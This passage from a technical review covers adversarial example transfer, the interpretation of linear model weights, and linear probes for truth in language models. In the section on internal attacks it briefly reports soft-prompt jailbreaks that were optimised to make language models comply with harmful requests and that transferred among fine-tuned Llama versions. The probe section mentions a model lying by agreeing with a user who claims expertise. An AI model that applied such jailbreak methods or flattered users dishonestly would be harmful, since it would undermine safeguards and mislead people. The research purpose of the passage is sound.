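An attacker who wants to turn class y into class j must raise the score of j relative to that of y. A perturbation r changes h by Wₑr, so it changes the gap between the scores by

(w_j − w_y)·Wₑr = [Wₑᵀ(w_j − w_y)]·r.

As with two classes, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length points along the vector in square brackets. Its component for input i is vᵢ·(w_j − w_y), where vᵢ is the encoder's direction for that input and w_j − w_y is the difference between the two classes' read-out vectors. The attacker therefore changes an input that is evidence for an unrelated class whenever that input's direction has a nonzero dot product with this difference. The best attack from class 2 to class 1 points along (1, −1, 0) in network A and (1, −1, 1.41) in network B. The cosine between these is 0.71, so the attack from A has 71% of the effect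 on B that a white-box attack of the same length would have.

Rotating the hidden layer changes none of this. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and let another network have the encoder QWₑ and the read-out vectors Qw_c. Its best perturbation points along

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_j − Qw_y) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_j − w_y) = Wₑᵀ(w_j − w_y),

as before. Only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them matter. Networks A and B are not rotations of each other, because classes 2 and 3 are 45° apart in A and 135° apart in B.

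Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations found by projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the input back whenever the perturbation exceeds the size limit. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. A close match is unsurprising in a linear network, because its gradient is always a combination of such vectors. Two attacks that do not use the network's exact gradients are a harder test. With 90 classes, their perturbations had cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 with the formula.

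### When networks choose the same arrangement

The researchers then varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. The classes were independent in one version, came in pairs that tended to occur together in another, and formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together in the third. For each version, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights and compared all 45 pairs of networks. The similarity column gives the correlation between two networks' lists of cosines between class directions, for six classes in two dimensions.

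| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Within pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around the ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Classes that often occur together would interfere with each other most, so training pushes their directions apart to limit the interference. The directions of paired classes end up perpendicular, but the pairs can lie at any angle to one another. The ring fixes the order of all the classes, so little besides the rotation is left to chance.

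The low figure for independent classes shows that networks can learn the same task accurately from the same distribution and still share almost no adversarial inputs. Unlike a ridge classifier, the narrow network has many equally good solutions when classes are independent. The part it doesn't share with other networks therefore comes from the random starting weights, and more data would not remove it.

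When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks made the network misclassify an input without changing the correct answer. With two dimensions, accuracy on inputs perturbed by 0.2 fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. In this task, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

A model can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs without overlap between class directions, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. The logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s is easy to fool, although it has only one weight vector and therefore no second class direction that could overlap with the first.

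### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score, according to the input gradient, and how much that class's read-out vector overlapped with w_j − w_y. They left out classes y and j because the two measures would have matched there by design.

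On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The overlaps were similar in networks trained from different starting weights, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, were closer together.

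This is good evidence that interference shapes attacks on these networks, but weaker evidence that it causes their vulnerability. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The same change raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this difference that low capacity does not explain the vulnerability. But accuracy under attack barely changed as the overlap fell, which also suggests that most of the vulnerability would remain without the interference.

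Regularisation may work differently here than in linear classifiers. In a vision transformer without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on the weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The penalty that makes linear classifiers more alike and harder to fool can therefore increase interference in a deep network.

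The arrangement also depends on which classes a network finds hard to tell apart. When the researchers started from a network pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. Shared interference in the last layer should therefore explain less of the transfer between heavily pretrained networks. But deepfake detectors with the same kind of pretraining shared more adversarial inputs, so they probably had other weaknesses in common, perhaps from earlier layers.

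### The same function in different coordinates

Rotating a network's hidden layer does not change the best attack on its input, so a successful transfer cannot show whether two networks use the same internal coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* tests this by perturbing the activations, the numbers inside the network, instead of the input. In its example of two equivalent networks, one with a rotated copy of the other's hidden layer, a perturbation of one network's activations typically has only 1/√H as much effect when applied to the other's, where H is the number of dimensions. For 512 dimensions that is about 4%, and the effect is as likely to help the right answer as to harm it.

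The paper's experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images of one CIFAR-10 class to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations fooled the original networks but rarely any others. Perturbations of the earliest layer's activations occasionally transferred, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

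Computing the activation perturbation from seven networks together did not help. Averaging over models should strengthen whatever they share, so this result suggests the networks' internal coordinates had little in common.

Internal attacks can transfer when two models have a common origin. In one paper, researchers attacked language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words, and optimised them to make a model comply with harmful requests. These prompts mostly failed on models trained by other developers, even when the internal width was the same. They worked well among 13 versions of one Llama model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The activations of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models.

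The paper accepts that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments support the distinction. When an input attack transfers, it shows that two models respond alike to a certain change in the input, but not that a given neuron or internal direction has the same role in both. A researcher who has worked out what a direction means in one network cannot assume that it means the same in another, even if the two share nearly all their adversarial inputs. Two-class linear classifiers on raw pixels have no hidden layer to rotate, so if two of them give the same score to every image, they must have the same weights.

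### Transfer as a measure of similarity

If attacks transfer between models that respond alike, the transfer rate could measure their similarity. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) build such a score in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They take the images that two networks both classify correctly, attack each network on those images, and average the rates at which each network's attacks fool the other. The score is the logarithm of this average.

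One study measured the similarity of 69 ImageNet classifiers, all of similar accuracy, by how well adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel transferred between them. The basic type of design, such as convolutional network or transformer, affected similarity most. The way a network first processes the image mattered about as much as its normalisation or activation functions.

Averaging the two directions hides any imbalance between them. The two support vector machines whose attacks succeeded 28% of the time one way and 5% the other would get the same score as a pair with 16.5% both ways. The score also relies on the assumption that an attack nearly always fools the network it was made for. Hwang and colleagues point out that this can fail for adversarially trained networks. For example, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes a robust network that white-box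 attacks fooled on only 14.2% of images, so its similarity score with itself would be low.

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared the internal activations of many convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. A decision tree predicted the success of some kinds of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

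CKA does not change when one network's activations are rotated, so it cannot detect whether two networks use the same internal coordinates. This may explain why some pairs of independent language models in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* had CKA scores as high as 0.99, even though soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independent models.

### Transferring attacks and transferring knowledge

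In knowledge transfer, engineers reuse a trained model by giving it a new final layer and training only that layer on a new task. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) relate the success of this method to the transfer of attacks. They measure how much an attack on one model changes another model's output, as a fraction of the change that a white-box attack would cause. For two linear scores, this fraction is the absolute value of their alignment.

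The new layer is an affine function, so it can only multiply a single score by a constant and add another constant. To turn the score w₁·x + b₁ into w₂·x + b₂, it would have to scale w₁ to equal w₂. The closest multiple of w₁ differs from w₂ by a vector of length ‖w₂‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂. At an alignment of cos θ = 0.5, this is 87% of the length of w₂.

Liang and colleagues prove a more general result for models with several outputs, and use the mismatch between gradients to bound the error of the reused model. For linear models and inputs of length at most 1, the reused model's root-mean-square error is at most the target's plus ‖w₂‖ sin θ. For nonlinear models, the bound includes a further term for how quickly their gradients change.

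The sign of the alignment does not matter because the new layer can multiply by a negative number. The two hospital models with an alignment of −0.6 therefore count as fairly similar here, even though a white-box attack on one makes the other more confident in the right answer.

For nonlinear models, the relation between the two outputs must also stay the same from one input to the next. For example, a small step in x changes |x| and x by amounts of the same size, so the fraction is 1 everywhere. But the changes have the same sign when x is positive and opposite signs when x is negative, so no affine function turns |x| into x. Liang and colleagues add a measure of this consistency, which is zero in the example if positive and negative inputs are equally common.

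The paper also proves that knowledge transfer implies attack transfer, but the proof allows for some change in the data distribution. Without that allowance, the implication can fail. For example, the two linear classifiers that use opposite halves of each digit produce scores that are useful for each other's tasks, but no attack transfers between them.

Liang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 images with different proportions of animals and vehicles, then tested how well attacks made on each one transferred to a network trained on vehicles from another collection, STL-10. Attacks transferred better from networks trained on a larger share of vehicles, and those networks also performed better on the STL-10 vehicles when given a new final layer. Five networks is a small sample, but a larger test gave similar results. The researchers grouped 15 visual tasks by how well attacks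 transferred between the models trained for them, and the groups roughly matched those from an earlier study of knowledge transfer.

### Why robust networks share more

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how small changes to an image affect two networks' losses. For each network, a sensitivity map records whether slightly increasing each colour value of each pixel would raise the loss, lower it or hardly change it. The similarity measure is the cosine between the two maps, and it was clearly positive only between robust networks. The pixels to which robust networks were sensitive lay mostly on the object in the picture, while those for ordinary networks were scattered like noise.

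The maps use a fixed sensitivity threshold, and robust networks have many more gradients near zero, so the threshold could affect the comparison. But the threshold cannot explain the similar result in *RobustBlack*, which compared the gradients directly.

These results seem to conflict with older reports that attacks transfer easily between ordinary networks, but much of the difference comes from the size of the perturbation and the kind of attack. The table gives the average success rate (%) of attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used against three ordinary networks of other designs. The attack designed for transfer is OPS, the strongest of six tested in the paper.

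| Attack | Any wrong class, 4/255 | Any wrong class, 16/255 | Chosen wrong class, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 2.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Attack designed for transfer | 14.3 | 71.9 | 11.7 |

The older tests mostly used large perturbations, which can compensate for low alignment, so they could have found frequent transfer even if the models' sensitivities overlapped little. *Shared Vulnerabilities* suggests instead that a large perturbation may damage the image enough to make any network misclassify it. But the plain attack had the same 16/255 limit on perturbation size and succeeded only 6.2% of the time, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

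The high alignments between linear digit classifiers do not conflict with these results either, because those classifiers were trained with the same method on two samples from a single collection. The ordinary ImageNet networks had four different designs.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) also used a limit of 16/255 and an attack designed for transfer. The table shows accuracy (%) after the attack, with each figure averaged over 32 pairs of networks. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

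| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

The two columns are hard to compare with each other because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even on unaltered images, but the targets within each column are the same. Switching from ordinary to robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 percentage points and that of ordinary targets by only 6. Robust networks therefore appear to share weaknesses that attacks built on ordinary surrogates mostly fail to exploit.

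Small perturbations still rarely transfer between robust networks, but white-box attacks on these networks also often fail. At a perturbation size of 4/255, plain attacks in *Shared Vulnerabilities* fooled other robust networks on 1.4% to 13.6% of images, while white-box attacks on the same networks succeeded on 14% to 42%. The transferred attacks therefore succeeded about a tenth to a third as often as the white-box attacks.

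The paper found a stronger effect in systems that answer questions about images. It kept the language model fixed and changed only the encoder, the part that processes the image. Attacks computed with one robust encoder, FARE, succeeded 11.6% of the time against another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a white-box attack. Both encoders come from adversarial fine-tuning of the same kind of ordinary encoder, CLIP. This common origin is not enough to explain their similarity, because attacks computed with CLIP itself never fooled either of them.

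## Can a linear model's weights be read as an explanation?

Researchers often call linear models interpretable because anyone can inspect every weight. In the classifier for 3s and 7s, the weights also determine the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues show the weights and their signs as images, and remark that a person would not easily connect the pattern of signs with either digit.

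A linear classifier responds only to the part of an image that lies along its weight vector, however large the other parts are. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares this to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. We can therefore predict exactly how the model will respond to any change, even if we can't tell from the weight image which strokes of the digit matter.

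Overfitting explains some of this, since weakly regularised weights look like noise. But weights can also mislead when a model has unlimited data.

### Weights and patterns

Brain researchers often train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes, and assume that the channels with large weights carry the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

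An extraction filter is a list of weights that recovers a signal from the data, while an activation pattern lists how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each channel. A classifier's weight vector is a filter. It has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and a single weight may serve either purpose.

Suppose the class is s = ±1 and there are two inputs,

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

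where d is an unrelated disturbance, such as a heartbeat. Subtracting the second input from the first gives s exactly, so the best weight vector is (1, −1). Both weights are the same size, although x₂ contains no trace of the signal.

To turn a filter w into a pattern a, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ:

a = Σw / (variance of w·x).

With several filters, the columns of a matrix W, the formula becomes A = ΣWS⁻¹, where S is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals. For a single filter, the division changes only the length of the pattern, and each entry of Σw is the covariance between one input and the score. If d has variance D, the example gives

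Σw = (1 + D − D, D − D) = (1, 0),

which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

Any good model of this task needs x₂. If d is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 63% of the time, one that uses only x₂ is right half the time, and one that uses both is always right. Ridge regression with penalty α learns weights proportional to (D + α, −D), or (10, −9) when α = 1. Models trained on separate samples therefore have almost the same weights.

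Good models also share a weakness. With weights of (1, −1), raising x₂ by more than 1 gives every positive example a negative score. This perturbation transfers between all good models, even though x₂ is uncorrelated with the class and so is not a useful feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. A direction can therefore transfer without being a predictive feature by itself. Unlike the useless component in Goh's mixed features, which could be dropped without loss, x₂ is essential to the classifier.

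An uninformative input can even receive the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are ±1.5 in one channel and zero in the other, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The output of the best linear classifier has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. Its weights are (1, 2), while its pattern is (1, 0). To move an input at a class mean to the boundary, an attacker must change either the first channel by 1.5 or the second by only 0.75.

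A linear model's weights match the pattern of differences between two classes if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated, so when the weights of a model that separates 3s from 7s are displayed as an image, they do not show where the two digits differ.

Replacing the weights with the pattern does not solve the problem, because the pattern leaves out how the model responds. For ordinary least squares, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is the covariance of each input with the label, which is proportional to the difference between the class means. Anyone could compute it without training a model. Someone who saw only the pattern (1, 0) would not expect a change in x₂ to affect the model's output. The conversion is useful for locating a signal, as in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*,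 which applies it to support vector machines trained on connections between brain regions.

### Can an explanation be both meaningful and faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determines a model's output. Ilyas and colleagues argue from their account of non-robust features that a faithful explanation of an ordinary model has to include patterns people cannot perceive, so it will not make sense to them. Methods that make explanations look more natural hide patterns that the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful unless researchers change how they train the model.

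The digit classifier and the networks trained on fixed-target images both fit this argument. The classifier's weights fully describe its behaviour, but people cannot recognise what they show. If one of the networks labels an altered image of a dog "cat", a heat map that highlights the dog's ears would look sensible but give the wrong reason for the label.

However, the argument depends on people being unable to understand fragile patterns, and the definition of a non-robust feature does not require that. In the earlier task with four-pixel images, the linear classifier relies on a fragile difference in brightness, but "images with a vertical line are slightly brighter" is a faithful explanation that people can understand.

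Robust features can also produce misleading weights. In the two-input example, an attacker who can change each input by at most 0.25 can lower x₁ − x₂ by at most 0.5, which is never enough to change the answer, so the feature is robust. A person reading the weights one by one would still conclude that x₂ carries the signal. The explanation "the model subtracts the heartbeat" is meaningful and faithful, but we need to know what the inputs measure and how they are related to arrive at it.

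The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing for images, where the fragile patterns may be spread over thousands of pixels and have no familiar name.

### Does robust training make weights easier to read?

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training makes a model's weights easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the weights of a maxout network trained this way on MNIST and found them "significantly more localized and interpretable" than those of a network trained without it. They judged this by eye and did not test whether other people could interpret the weights.

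The new network had to be larger, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Its average error rate on ordinary digits was 0.78%, compared with 0.94% for the original network. But when it misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

For logistic regression, adversarial training under a per-component limit of ε amounts to minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

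The attack always lowers the model's margin by ε‖w‖₁, so in adversarial training a weight is useful only if it adds more to the margin than the attack can subtract. This tends to remove the many small weights that make an image of the weights hard to read. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training resembles an ordinary penalty on absolute weights, but its effect can fade once the model is confident. If the model already fits the data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

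The Gaussian analysis by Ilyas and colleagues suggests another reason for the improvement. Adversarial training can turn the weight vector towards the difference between the class means, which is the pattern rather than the filter. In the earlier example with one robust and one fragile component, the cosine between the weight vector and this difference rises from 0.05 to 0.26. Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls, as it did in the networks trained on tissue slides.

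Adversarial training does not remove the misleading weight on x₂, an input that carries no signal. With ε = 0.25, the weights (1, −1) still classify every example correctly under attack, while any other direction leaves part of the disturbance in the output, so the trained classifier keeps a large weight on x₂. Weights that look clearer after robust training can still include some that only cancel noise.

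### Do linear probes find the same direction?

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Researchers use probes to detect properties such as toxicity or truthfulness, and often treat the probe's weight vector as the network's direction for that property. This interpretation seems more plausible if probes trained on different data have weight vectors that point in the same direction. The probes must come from the same network for this comparison to make sense, because separately trained networks use different internal coordinates.

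Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes, each on a different set of 500 examples from the same distribution. The average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, about the same as for weakly regularised logistic classifiers of 8s and 9s. The private part of each probe is therefore about 1.7 times as long as the shared part, by the formula for shared and private parts.

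*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) applied the conversion from filters to patterns to 150 probes. The probes predicted which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The table gives median cosines. The last two rows compare five versions of each probe, trained on different parts of the data, and use the cosine between the least similar pair.

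| Vectors compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights of two versions | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns of two versions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes' weights were fairly similar to one another but pointed far from the direction in which the two classes differed, so similarity between probes does not show that their weights describe that difference. The similarity is also higher than it would be with separate samples, because any two probes shared three-quarters of their training questions.

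Probes trained on different tasks are less alike. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 and transferred poorly, though the probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. When a penalty forced the probes to use only a few activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of those activations. This low overlap may overstate the difference between the probes, because such a penalty can pick different members of a group of correlated activations.

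*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions were more consistent in more capable language models. Probes for machine-generated text also agree fairly well. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared probes trained on 16 datasets and found that their cosine similarity was high within each benchmark and moderate between benchmarks, and that the probes transferred well.

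### Two kinds of agreement

A low cosine does not necessarily mean that two probes behave differently. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations may vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, while the ordinary cosine counts them all equally. They use a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data,

(w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)),

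which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In a straight-line fit, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), extended the test to 24 datasets and three language models. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The relation was weaker (79%) for probes that use the difference between class means. The paper also proves that the relation is nearly linear when the classes are balanced and well separated and the scores are Gaussian.

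The ordinary cosine still determines whether a Euclidean attack on the activations transfers from one probe to another. The two boundaries tilted by 81° in opposite directions have a weighted cosine of 0.9999 but an ordinary cosine of −0.95. Two probes can therefore be interchangeable as detectors even when adversarial perturbations don't transfer between them.

### Do probes fail together?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others, but all of them scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the user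 asked the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on both kinds of lying, so the activations contained the necessary information. The five probes all missed it, failing on the same datasets, but we cannot tell from results near chance whether they misjudged the same individual statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found a more systematic failure. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to zero, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

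The early probes had mostly learned a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not", just as the scan brightness predicted disease in opposite ways at two hospitals. At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 10%. Probes trained on separate lists of affirmative sentences could therefore agree closely and still get the same negated sentences wrong.
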